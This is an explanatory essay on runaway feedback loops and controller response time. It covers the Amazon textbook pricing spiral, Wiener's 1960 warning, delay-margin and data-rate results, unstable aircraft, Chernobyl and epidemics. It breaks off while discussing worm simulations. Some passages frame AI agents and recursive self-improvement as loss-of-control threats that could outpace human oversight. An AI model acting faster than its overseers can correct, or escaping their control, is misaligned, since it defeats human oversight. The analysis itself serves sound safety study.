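# Runaway feedback loops in AI-driven systems and the limits of response time

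## What a runaway feedback loop is

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output becomes part of its input. For example, a thermostat switches the heater off once the room is warm enough, which keeps the temperature near its setting. This loop is balancing because it shrinks disturbances, and engineers call it negative feedback. A loop can also make disturbances grow. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum from the speaker, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the cycle repeats until the hum becomes a shriek. Engineers call this kind of reinforcing loop positive feedback, whether or not its effects are desirable.

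A runaway feedback loop is a reinforcing loop whose effect grows from one cycle to the next until something limits it. In automated systems, the worry is that the effect could grow too fast for people and safeguards to notice and correct the problem before it does damage. This worry first arose in practice with trading programs. It now extends to AI agents (AI systems that carry out sequences of actions with software tools, with little or no human approval of each step) and to AI systems that help build their successors.

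### Gain and cycle time

The loop gain, *g*, of a simple feedback loop is the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. The cycle time, *T*, is how long each trip takes. A disturbance of initial size *x* has size *xgⁿ* after *n* trips, so it grows if *g* is above one and dies out if *g* is below one.

A reinforcing loop therefore does not always run away. With a gain of 0.9, a steady push of one unit comes back as 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, and the sum settles at 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten units. This tenfold amplification may do harm, but the sum grows without limit only when the gain is one or more.

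If a loop's gain *g* is above one, its growth rate is *a* = ln(*g*)/*T*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *T* is the time for one pass around the loop. The doubling time is 0.693/*a*.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, a postdoc in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, profnath for $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, for $2,198,177.95.

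Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by reloading the page. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each rule makes sense alone. Retailers commonly undercut rivals by a small amount. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed the margin to buy a copy elsewhere.

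Multiplying the two rules together gives a loop gain of 1.2684. With a cycle time of one day, prices grow at a rate of 0.238 per day and double every 2.9 days. Starting from $2,198,177.95, one trip round the loop should give about $2.79 million, and Eisen recorded both copies at nearly $2.8 million the next day. Two trips should give $3,536,675, and by that evening the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57. Ten trips should give a price within $100 of the actual peak, which was $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

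The calculated price is much further off if the multipliers are even slightly wrong. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) rounds bordeebook's markup to 127%, and using that figure for ten cycles gives a price about $110,000 too low. Over those cycles, an error of one part in two thousand in the gain grows to one part in two hundred in the price, and it keeps growing with each further cycle.

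On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. Nobody recorded the price at which the spiral had begun, but if it was about that level, the more expensive copy would have taken 41 days to reach the $2.2 million that Eisen's lab saw. For much of its run, a loop like this produces numbers that nobody has a reason to look at. The price would have passed $1,000 in the second week, which a rare academic book might plausibly cost, and reached about $105,000 after four weeks.

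Neither program was written to raise prices without limit. Prices rose because the two programs' pricing factors multiplied to more than 1, and no one person had chosen that product. If profnath had undercut by more than 21%, the same two programs would have driven prices down.

### Why shorter cycles matter more

Either a higher gain or a shorter cycle raises the growth rate. They do not raise it equally, because the gain enters through a logarithm and the cycle time does not. Here is the booksellers' loop with one number changed at a time:

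| Loop gain | Cycle time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.268 | 1 day | 2.9 days |
| 1.609 | 1 day | 1.5 days |
| 1.268 | 12 hours | 1.5 days |
| 1.268 | 1 hour | 2.9 hours |
| 1.268 | 1 second | 2.9 seconds |

To match the hourly loop while repricing once a day, the sellers would have needed a daily gain of about 300, and no shop raises its prices three-hundredfold overnight. Switching to hourly repricing requires changing only one setting, and repricing every second is not much more unusual. Automation matters here mainly because software can cut the cycle time by a factor of thousands without anyone choosing a more aggressive rule.

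### Response time

A loop that does not stop by itself needs a controller to stop it. Control engineers use this term for anything that measures a system and acts to correct it, such as a valve, a program, a person or a government agency. The controller's response time is the delay from the start of a change to when a correction takes effect. It consists of the time taken to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, decide what to do, and act.

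Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use a coarser split into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing can fail because indicators lag behind events, decision-making because of paralysis, and intervention because it comes at the wrong moment. They also treat too little reaction time as a shortage of capacity, on a par with too little force. Similarly, a car's stopping distance is its reaction distance plus its braking distance, so even perfect brakes will not save a driver who has no time to react, as AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* notes.

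In the booksellers' case, nearly all of the delay came before the sellers noticed the problem. Counting back from the peak at one cycle a day suggests that Eisen's lab first saw the prices around 8 April. The lab had most of the diagnosis a day or two later, but it could not change the prices. Once profnath noticed, it ended the loop by setting one new price. By then the price had risen almost elevenfold since the lab first saw it. In general, an effect growing exponentially at rate *a* multiplies by *e* to the power *aR* during a response time *R*, so each further doubling time of delay doubles the effect to be corrected.

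The time budget is the longest response time that keeps the harm below a stated limit. Separately, a correction can come too late to work at all. For an unstable system, in which a small disturbance grows unless corrected, control theory gives exact bounds on how late a correction can come and still stabilize the system.

If the response is too slow for the loop, one can speed up the response or slow down the loop. The systems analyst Donella Meadows preferred slowing the loop. She ranked twelve places to intervene in a system, with the most effective first, and called the list a work in progress. The gain around the reinforcing loops comes seventh, the strength of the balancing loops eighth, and the length of delays relative to the system's rate of change ninth. Delays are often hard to shorten, and *Leverage Points* quotes a passage in which Meadows says that slowing the system achieves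 more than wishing the delays were shorter. Her view is a judgement from experience rather than a theorem. The booksellers' case fits it well enough, since a price ceiling in either program would have done more than a seller checking the listings twice as often.

### Saturation

Most loops stop growing when they run out of what feeds them, which is called saturation. An epidemic grows while each patient infects more than one other person, and it slows as fewer people are left to infect. The shriek from the loudspeaker levels off at the loudest sound the amplifier can make.

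Saturation is the usual reason that alarming growth ends without the feared harm, so anyone who extrapolates an exponential should explain why saturation will not happen first. But the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data, because in the standard logistic model a loop that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows at nine tenths of its original proportional rate. The ceiling may also be well above the level at which the harm is done, as in an epidemic that saturates only after infecting most of the people it could.

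The booksellers' loop had almost no natural limit, because a listed price is a number in a database and raising it doesn't use up any resource. Loops made of information often have no natural limit until they affect something physical or somebody's money.

### Wiener's warning

The worry that machines might outpace their correction is older than trading programs. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, put it to a meeting of American scientists in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* printed the lecture on 6 May 1960. (The stock market's "flash crash", a very fast fall in prices followed by a quick recovery, came fifty years later to the day.)

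In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may understand a machine too late to intervene. He was answering the comforting assumption that a machine built by humans must stay open to human interference. He granted that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but a machine can finish its task long before anyone grasps how it did so, and by then criticism is no longer relevant. To ward off disaster, human understanding would have to develop in step with the machine's performance. He compared the problem to a driver who reacts to what he sees but can't stop the car before it hits a wall.

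Wiener wrote that human action is itself a feedback process, and that the power to change a machine's course is not enough without the information to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they no longer sense the muscles' position. The sorcerer's apprentice in the fable has a worse form of the same problem, because he sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. If he had had to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

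Wiener summed this up by saying that two controllers with very different time scales do not work well together, whichever is faster.

### What optimisation adds

Wiener's other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory makes bottles at a steady pace, so the stock grows linearly and this is not strictly a runaway loop, but slow correction can still ruin the owner. The example shows a system that maximizes a measured result (bottles) and does not respond to the result its owner wants (sales).

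A system of that kind can strengthen a reinforcing loop that it is part of. The booksellers' programs applied fixed multipliers, whereas a program that learns changes its behaviour in whatever direction raises its score. If an action raises the score partly because its effects feed back and raise it again, the program settles on that action, even if nobody designed or noticed the loop. When growth slows, the program tries variations until the score climbs again. Those variations may raise the loop's gain from 0.95, at which it would have died out, to above 1, at which it keeps growing.

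Whether this happens depends on the measure the program learns from, even if the learning method is the same. If bordeebook's program had learned its markup from profit, it would have tried a lower markup after a few days without a sale at $3 million, and the optimiser would have acted as a balancing loop. If it had learned from the listed value of the stock, every round with profnath would have rewarded a higher markup, and the price would have risen faster than it did.

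Wiener connected speed and purpose in a 1960 article in *Science*. If people use a machine whose action is too fast and too irrevocable for them to intervene, he wrote, they had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. His warning implies that people have to get more right at the start when they can correct less along the way.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM answered Wiener in *Science* that September. As evidence that machines could surprise their makers, Wiener had cited a checkers program, of the kind Samuel had built, that learned to beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel did not think this showed any independence. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, barring the odd malfunction, nothing comes out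 of it that nobody put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press of the time treated the two men much as it treats AI's critics and defenders now.

Samuel may well be right that a machine is not a genie and has no will, but that does not answer the argument about time. The booksellers' programs fit his description. Each did exactly what its owner had told it to do, with no malfunction and no will of its own, and the price of a $35 book still rose to $23 million. Instructions can lead strictly to a result that nobody worked out in advance, especially when they belong to two different firms.

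Samuel did not change his mind. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears "largely unjustified", given the good that computers had done. Twenty-one years without catastrophe is some evidence for his view. More usefully, Samuel criticised Wiener's forecasts, as distinct from his fears, because connecting computers to the physical world had proved much harder than people expected in the early 1950s, which had held back the automatic factory. A loop runs no faster than its slowest step, so if that step is a lorry delivery or a laboratory experiment, a faster computer elsewhere in the loop makes little difference.

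*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, credits Wiener with identifying the problem of purpose and the statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1966, with identifying the danger of rapid recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build the next ones, until people lose control. This is a reinforcing loop because each round produces systems that are better able to carry out the next.

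### Runaway processes among AI assistants

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, defines runaway processes by feedback loops that accelerate the process itself, and notes that these loops typically arise when many agents interact. Its examples are the flash crash, the peacock's tail and thrashing in computers. The peacock's tail grew because females that preferred long tails had sons with long tails and daughters that shared the preference. Thrashing happens when programs compete for memory and force the computer to keep swapping data in and out. The swapping loads the processor, which delays the work that would have freed the memory.

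"Accelerate the process itself" can mean two things. In ordinary exponential growth, the gain and the cycle time stay constant, but the effect grows by more each cycle because there is more of it to multiply. The booksellers' loop worked this way. A loop may also shorten its own cycle. If each cycle takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of cycles fits into ten times the length of the first. No real loop can keep speeding up forever, because some step always stops getting shorter. But even a few such cycles would mean that a time budget calculated at the start allowed far too much time.

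The paper predicts that such loops will be hard to foresee among AI assistants, because the conditions that trigger them may not be obvious. It calls for research on detecting them early and for circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically pause activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. One reason it gives is hysteresis. In models of how cooperation evolves, a small change in conditions can tip a society out of cooperating, and reversing that change does not restore cooperation. That takes a larger change in the opposite direction. In such cases, a correction that would have been more than enough earlier may fail later, even if nothing has grown in the meantime.

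They do not regard all runaway processes as bad. AI assistants might help people find new ideas, which would go into the training data of later assistants, and discovery would compound. The mathematics is the same, but people want the result. A rule that broke every loop with a gain above one would also stop much economic growth.

### The argument in five premises

The case for alarm comes in many versions, most of them loose. Set out so that one can test it, it goes like this:

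1. Some loops that run through automated systems have a gain above one.
2. Automation shortens their cycle time.
3. The response time of the people and safeguards in charge does not shrink along with it.
4. Growth does not saturate before the harm becomes serious.
5. Nobody can undo the harm afterwards.

If all five premises hold for the same loop at the same time, a serious and lasting harm is complete before any correction takes effect. It is easy to forget that they must hold together when one example illustrates the first premise and a different one illustrates the fifth.

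The first premise is close to certain as stated, since two booksellers are enough to prove it. How common such loops are, and how far their gain exceeds one, is an open question in most fields. The second premise is true of prices and messages, but Samuel's factories are the reason to doubt that it holds everywhere. The booksellers' cycle lasted a day, so a person with a price list could have kept up. Automation mainly removed the person who would have balked at $3,000.

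Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. AI Impacts bases its version of the argument on the idea that people need time to make choices that are better than random, then lists the objection that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. That objection is strong for detection and diagnosis, which software can often take over, but weaker for decisions that belong to a board or a legislature. AI Impacts also notes that the argument seems to count against a wide range of technologies, many of which turned out fine. That is a fair complaint about a version that mentions only speed. Premises four and five are included partly to address it, because they exclude fast technologies whose effects level off early or fade.

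The fifth distinguishes the book about flies from the worrying cases. Its loop had a gain well above one and no apparent ceiling, and the sellers took more than a week to respond. But once profnath entered a new price, bordeebook's program lowered its own within the day, and Eisen reports no sale at any of the prices in between.

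## How much delay a controller can tolerate

The booksellers' spiral needed only one correction, but most unstable systems need repeated corrections because every new disturbance starts to grow. An aircraft that tends to pitch its nose up or down, for example, needs many small corrections a second. Each relies on a measurement that is already old when the correction takes effect, and control theory gives exact limits on how old that measurement can be.

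### The simplest unstable system

Let *x* be the distance between a system and where it should be. Left alone, this distance grows at rate *a*. A controller pushes back in proportion to the distance, with strength *k*, but it acts on the distance as it was a time *τ* earlier:

*x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)*

Here *x′* is the rate at which *x* changes. With no delay the right-hand side is (*a* − *k*)*x*, so the distance shrinks whenever *k* is larger than *a*. With a delay, *x* may overshoot and swing. The longer the delay, the longer the swings take to die out, and at some critical delay they stop dying out. There *x* follows a steady wave, cos(*ωt*), and putting that wave into the equation gives two conditions:

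*a = k·cos(ωτ)* and *ω = k·sin(ωτ)*

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(*ωτ*) = *ω*/*a*, which rearranges to *aτ* = *ωτ*/tan(*ωτ*). The sine and cosine are both positive, so *ωτ* is between 0 and 90 degrees at the first critical delay. An angle in this range, measured in radians, is smaller than its tangent, so *aτ* is below 1. A controller of any strength therefore loses control of the system at some delay shorter than 1/*a*, which is 1.44 doubling times.

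Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, derive this limit and remark that the literature had not stated it explicitly. They also show that the tolerable delay shrinks steadily as the correction gets stronger. Their formula, arccos(*a*/*k*)/√(*k*² − *a*²), gives these values:

| Correction strength *k* | Longest tolerable delay, in doubling times |
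|---|---|
| barely above *a* | 1.44 |
| 1.1*a* | 1.35 |
| 1.5*a* | 1.09 |
| 2*a* | 0.87 |
| 5*a* | 0.40 |
| 10*a* | 0.21 |

When a controller acts late, a stronger correction can make things worse. Suppose a system's distance from its target starts at 1 and doubles every day if uncorrected, and the controller works one day behind. No correction arrives on the first day, so the distance reaches 2 whatever the strength. With a strength of 1.1*a*, it rises to about 2.5 by day 3, then falls below 1 by day 7.

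With a strength of 2*a* the distance falls sooner, to 1.2 on day 2. But the controller is still responding to day 1's reading of 2.0, and it pushes the distance past zero to −1.2 on day 3. It keeps pushing downwards until the negative readings reach it, so the distance is −2.8 on day 4. Correcting for that takes the distance to +4.0 on day 7, and the swings keep growing.

The longer a controller's delay, the weaker its corrections have to be, but if their strength falls below the growth rate *a*, they can't stop the growth. Once the delay reaches 1/*a*, any correction strong enough to stop the growth is too strong for the delay.

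### The limit for any fixed rule

Pushing in proportion to the distance is a crude rule. A better rule might also use the trend or the whole record of past measurements. The most delay that any such rule can tolerate depends on the system's poles.

A pole is a number that describes one way a system moves when nobody interferes. The motion grows at that rate if the pole is positive and fades if it is negative. If the motion also swings, its pole is a complex number whose imaginary part gives the frequency of the swing. The system above has one pole, *a*. A stick balanced upright on a palm has a positive pole that is larger for shorter sticks. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, recommend trying this at home with an extendable pointer, since people tend to expect a short stick to be easier to balance.

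A linear time-invariant controller follows a rule that never changes, and its response doubles if its measurements double. Its delay margin is the largest delay such that the same controller keeps the system stable at every shorter delay. Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in Theorem 7 of *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that if a system has a real unstable pole *p*, no such controller has a delay margin above 2/*p*, or about 2.9 doubling times.

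The proof replaces the delay with a simpler element that also shifts waves in time without changing their size. Middleton and Miller chose the element so that, at one setting, the controller cannot detect the growing motion. No controller can stabilise a motion it cannot detect, so every controller must fail at or before that setting. At the frequency where a controller fails, some true delay of less than 2/*p* shifts the wave by the same amount, so that delay also makes the controller fail.

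For a system with a single unstable pole and no other complications, some controllers can tolerate delays as close to the bound of 2/*p* as one likes. They get beyond 1/*p* by responding to the trend as well as the distance. Middleton and Miller do not offer these controllers as practical designs, because a small error in the strength of the correction is enough to destabilize the system.

The bound is lower if a correction first moves the reading the wrong way. Engineers describe this effect with a second number, *z*, which is large when the wrong-way movement is brief. For *z* above *p*, the bound becomes 2/*p* − 2/*z*. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist's *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* gives an example in which *p* is 0.1081 and *z* is 10, so the bound drops only from 18.5 to 18.3. If *z* were only twice *p*, the bound would be half of 2/*p*, and it falls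 to zero as *z* approaches *p*.

With several unstable poles, 2/*p* for the fastest pole *p* is still an upper bound on the tolerable delay, but nobody has a general formula for the exact maximum. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2019) describes finding the maximum as an open problem.

### What escapes the limit

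A system that is stable by itself tolerates any delay, because a controller can leave it alone. Middleton and Miller also show that no limit on delay applies if the only unstable poles are at zero, which means that the system drifts without compounding. Wiener's bottle factory, with its steadily growing stock, is one such system. If growth is zero in the equation above, the loop is stable as long as *kτ* is below π/2. An owner whose sales figures are six months old can therefore keep the stock stable by closing at most about 26% of the gap per month.

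The bound of 2/*p* also assumes a single controller that must cope with every delay up to the limit. If an engineer knows the delay exactly, the controller can act on a forecast of the distance at the time its correction will arrive. To make the forecast, it multiplies the latest measurement by *e* to the power *aτ*, to allow for growth during the delay, and subtracts the effect of corrections already on their way. If the forecast is right, each correction fits the distance when it arrives, and the delay doesn't threaten stability, however long it is.

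Kunisch and Rodrigues use a predictor like this for processes that spread like heat, with an estimator to fill in what the sensors don't measure. The predictor needs the right value for the delay. *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) gives guarantees for a predictor built around one fixed delay, but they hold only while the true delay stays close to that value.

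Controllers that change their rule over time are another exception. In earlier work, Miller and Daniel Davison showed that for any upper limit an engineer sets on an uncertain delay, there is a time-varying controller that can handle every delay up to that limit. So for a system that doubles three times before people respond, the theorem proves only that no single unchanging linear rule can control it and also work at every shorter delay. It does not prove that people can never control such a system.

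### The price of prediction

None of these methods changes what happens before the first correction arrives. With any controller, a disturbance grows to 2 to the power *n* times its original size during a delay of *n* doubling times.

Leong and Doyle prove a matching result for loops with fixed linear rules. At the worst frequency, such a loop multiplies measurement errors by at least *e* to the power *pτ*, which is again 2 to the power *n*. They take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between a person's eye and hand. However skilled the person is, this delay gives an amplification of at least 3.2 for a one-metre stick and at least 10 for a 25-centimetre stick, even if they watch the tip, which is the best place to look. With an amplification of 10, a visual error of a few millimetres becomes a swing of a few centimetres.

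A forecast also depends on the estimated growth rate. If that estimate is 5% too low, a forecast ten doubling times ahead will be 29% too low. A controller that uses prediction to compensate for delay therefore needs accurate forecasts to remain stable, and that accuracy gets harder to reach with each additional doubling time of delay.

### One bit per doubling time

Besides a short enough delay, a controller needs enough information. If it knows only that *x* lies somewhere in a range one unit wide, then one doubling time later the range is two units wide. A single yes-or-no answer about which half contains *x* brings it back to one unit. If answers come less than once per doubling time, the range grows without limit, whatever the controller does.

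Under the data-rate theorem, stabilising a system takes at least one bit of information per doubling time. If several motions are growing, their requirements add up. *Effects of Time Delay on Feedback Stabilisation over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2005) gives the minimum as 1.44 times the sum of the unstable poles, in bits per second.

For most systems, a controller needs very little information. The booksellers' loop needed about a third of a bit a day. A quarterly statistic accurate to three digits carries about ten bits, so in principle it could keep up with something that doubles every nine days, even though that thing would grow a thousandfold between publications. Delay is usually the tighter constraint, and it also means the controller needs a cleaner signal. For a single unstable pole, Braslavsky and colleagues found that the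 ratio of signal power to noise power has to rise by a factor of 4 for each doubling time of delay, so a delay of three doubling times requires a ratio 64 times as high.

The bits must also be about the motion that is growing. The original theorem assumes perfect measurements and a limited-capacity link between sensor and controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the sensor as the bottleneck. It proves that the measurements must carry information about the unstable motion at least as fast as that motion expands. If the sensors lose that information, nothing later in the loop can restore it. An institution may collect a great deal of data and still fall short of this standard if little of the data concerns the runaway process.

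### Bode's integral and two unstable aircraft

At each frequency, a control loop multiplies a disturbance by a factor called the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. The engineer Hendrik Bode found that the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, comes to zero if the system is stable without feedback. For an unstable system, the total is π times the sum of the unstable poles. Reducing disturbances at some frequencies therefore amplifies them at others, and in an unstable system the amplification must outweigh the reduction on this logarithmic scale.

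Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, built his 1989 prize lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, around this integral. In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. In theory, the designer could spread the dirt thinly over infinitely many frequencies. But real hardware stops responding predictably above some frequency, called the available bandwidth, so the dirt has to fit below that.

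Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for efficiency, which left it highly unstable at lower speeds. Its pole reached 6 per second, so a deviation doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

He put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and asked for good control up to 3. By Bode's integral, the peak in sensitivity then can't be lower than *e* to the power (6π + 3)/40, or about 1.7. The best design with such a peak had a phase margin of 35 degrees, meaning the loop could take 35 degrees of extra lag before going unstable. The military standard was 45. Several design teams had spent years arguing over who was doing something wrong, but no controller could have met the standard under those constraints. The aircraft flew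 on a special exemption and made 374 test flights without an accident.

NASA revisited the calculation when the X-59, a supersonic aircraft with a quiet boom, had trouble meeting its margins. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* confirmed the integral on detailed models of the X-29. Stein's figure of 40 for the available bandwidth was also about right, but he had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computer. It in fact came mostly from the actuators together with the control law, which had raised the bandwidth from about 25. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, not only on the hardware.

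The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a pole of 3.1 per second at worst. It is not much easier to control, however, because its structure begins to flex at about 33 radians per second, roughly half the frequency at which the X-29's did. When Grauer estimated the bandwidth from the hardware alone, the integral gave overly optimistic results for 203 modelled flight conditions, though direct checks of those models still found adequate margins. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

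His tables also show that real controllers tolerate much less delay than the theoretical limit. For the X-29 at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, the pole is 5.1 per second, and 2/*p* is 0.39 seconds. The phase margin of the actual control system allows 0.043 seconds of extra delay, about a ninth of that. Engineers give up most of the theoretical margin to get good handling and protection against errors in their models, so a response time just under 2/*p* does not show that a system is safe.

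### How delayed neutrons slow a reactor

A nuclear reactor is a reinforcing loop that people control well, mainly because the cycle happens to be slow. Each splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, so one generation of neutrons is one trip round the loop. In a typical water-cooled reactor, a generation takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. With a loop gain of 1.001, the power would double every 0.07 seconds, and 2/*p* would be 0.2 seconds. Control rods, which slide into the core to absorb neutrons, could not respond that quickly.

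About 0.65% of the neutrons come late, from fragments of the split nuclei that take around 13 seconds on average to release them. These neutrons raise the average cycle time to about 0.085 seconds (0.0065 times 13 seconds), more than 800 times the length of a prompt generation. With the same gain of 1.001, the power now takes roughly a minute to double, and 2/*p* is two to three minutes, which gives motors plenty of time to move the rods.

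This protection ends at a gain of about 1.0065, above which the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction growing without the delayed ones. At 1.01 the power doubles about every 0.02 seconds. The excess over one is ten times what it is at 1.001, but growth is thousands of times faster, so a doubling time measured at 1.001 would not predict the one at 1.01.

Stein's most serious example was the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In that type of reactor, more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which made more steam, and at low power no other effect outweighed this one. The rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts. On the night of the accident, the operators were running a test at 200 megawatts. They had six to eight control rods in the core, where the rules required thirty, and had switched off several automatic shutdown circuits.

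When steam built up, the control system drove in all the available rods at full speed, but the power still rose to an estimated hundred times the reactor's rating. Stein estimated from the final seconds of the record that the unstable pole was at 1.5 to 2.0 per second, a doubling time of about 0.4 seconds. He compared controlling it to balancing a ten-foot stick, which anyone can do. The rods failed because there were too few of them and they moved too slowly.

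### Where markets and institutions differ

The theorems mostly assume that the system is linear, that its growth rate *a* is known, and that correction is continuous. The first assumption failed at Chernobyl because the available correction was limited, whereas a linear model allows a correction of any size. If the strongest possible correction is *U*, the controller cannot reverse a deviation larger than *U*/*a*. With a delay of *n* doubling times, the original disturbance must be smaller than *U*/*a* by a factor of 2 to the power *n*. Swedish Gripen fighters crashed in 1989 and 1993 because their control surfaces could not move as fast as their control laws required. A central bank with finite reserves and a safety team that can review only so many incidents a day are also limited in how much they can correct. Other departures from linearity help the controller, especially saturation of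 the growth itself.

Physics fixes the growth rate for a stick, but people can change the growth rate of a loop they are part of. Either bookseller could have changed the loop's growth rate overnight by changing its own pricing rule. People also react to the danger and to the controller. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020), a control engineer's study of governments acting on daily test reports, fitted a model to four national outbreaks. In China and France, the growth slowed well before the lockdowns could have had any effect, possibly because people had grown cautious on their own.

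The strength of the correction is often just as uncertain. Casella cites an estimate that a lockdown cuts the reproduction number (how many people each patient infects) by anything from 10% to 80%. In the simple equation, a controller that acts one doubling time late has to choose a strength between *a* and 1.67*a*. A government is unlikely to hit such a narrow range when its estimate of its main measure's effect spans a factor of eight. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that uncertainty about the system also increases the amount of information needed.

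Institutions also act at intervals. *Covid-19 and Flattening the Curve* (2020) simulated an epidemic policy that could change every 1, 7 or 15 days, based on information 3, 7 or 20 days old. Holding a decision fixed between meetings adds, on average, half the interval to the delay. A committee that meets weekly adds three and a half days, and a board that meets quarterly adds about six weeks. For an epidemic that doubles every three days, 1/*a* is 4.3 days and 2/*p* is 8.7 days, so weekly meetings alone use up much of the tolerable delay, before counting the time needed to test patients.

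An institution can also take one drastic step instead of making continual corrections. Casella compared the two approaches in an epidemic. Mitigation, which Britain followed until 16 March 2020, lets the infection spread at a managed pace, so the government must keep correcting an unstable process. He found this infeasible if the reproduction number is well above one. Suppression turns growth into decline in a single step, and delay cannot make it oscillate. It can work if it is strong and early enough, but cases keep rising after the decision. In his model, active cases peaked at 8 times the number reported on the day of the decision in Italy, and at 10 times in France. The limits of 1/*a* and 2/*p* do not apply to a one-time shutdown, or to a circuit breaker that halts a market. The success of either depends on how large the harm has become by the time it takes effect.

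## The time available to stop a growing harm

Suppose a single action ends the growth for good, as profnath's new price did. It has to take effect before the harm passes some limit *H*. If the harm doubles every *D* and somebody detects it at size *x*, it reaches *H* after log₂(*H*/*x*) doublings, where log₂ counts how many times 1 must double to reach a given number. Counted from detection, the time budget is

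*D* × log₂(*H*/*x*)

Diagnosis, decision and action all have to fit into this time.

If the tolerable harm is 1,000 times the harm at detection, the budget is about ten doublings. That is 100 minutes if the harm doubles every ten minutes, and only ten minutes if it doubles every minute. Here is the slower case with one thing changed at a time:

| Change | Time budget |
|---|---|
| None (ratio of 1,000, doubling every 10 minutes) | 100 minutes |
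| Detection at a tenth of the size | 133 minutes |
| A limit ten times as high | 133 minutes |
| Growth half as fast | 199 minutes |
| Growth a tenth as fast | 16.6 hours |

Detecting the harm at a tenth of the size adds 3.3 doubling times to the time available to stop it, however much time there was before. Halving the growth rate gains as much time as detecting the harm at a thousandth of the size, which illustrates Meadows's preference for slowing the system.

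An error in the limit on harm has little effect on the estimated time available to stop it. If two people set limits that differ by a factor of two, their estimates differ by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more, because an estimate that is 30% too long makes the time available seem 30% longer than it is.

### A brake of limited strength

Many brakes remove harm at a limited rate *U* rather than stopping its growth outright. They fail once the harm exceeds *U*/*a*, where *a* is again the growth rate, so *U*/*a* replaces *H* in the formula if it is smaller than *H*.

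Suppose an IT team can clean 100 infected computers an hour. If infections double every hour, the limit *U*/*a* is 144 computers, and an outbreak starting from one computer reaches it in 7.2 hours. If infections double every ten minutes, the limit falls to 24 computers, and the outbreak reaches it in 46 minutes. Growth that is six times as fast cuts the time available by a factor of more than nine, because each doubling takes less time and the team can handle fewer infections.

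A brake that starts just in time also takes longer to clear the harm. Clearing it takes one doubling time if the harm is at half of *U*/*a* when the brake starts, 3.3 doubling times if it is at 90%, and 6.6 if it is at 99%.

### Testing the formula on computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines on a network without human help. Worms make a good test because their growth rate follows from a few known numbers. If each infected machine probes *r* random Internet addresses a second, and *N* of the 2³² possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines, the growth rate is *rN*/2³² per second.

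In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated worms modelled on Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in July 2001. They asked how quickly a defence would have to react to keep infections below a set share of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours, in 95 outbreaks out of 100. They first assumed ideal conditions, in which every uninfected machine receives the alert at the same moment and acts on it at once.

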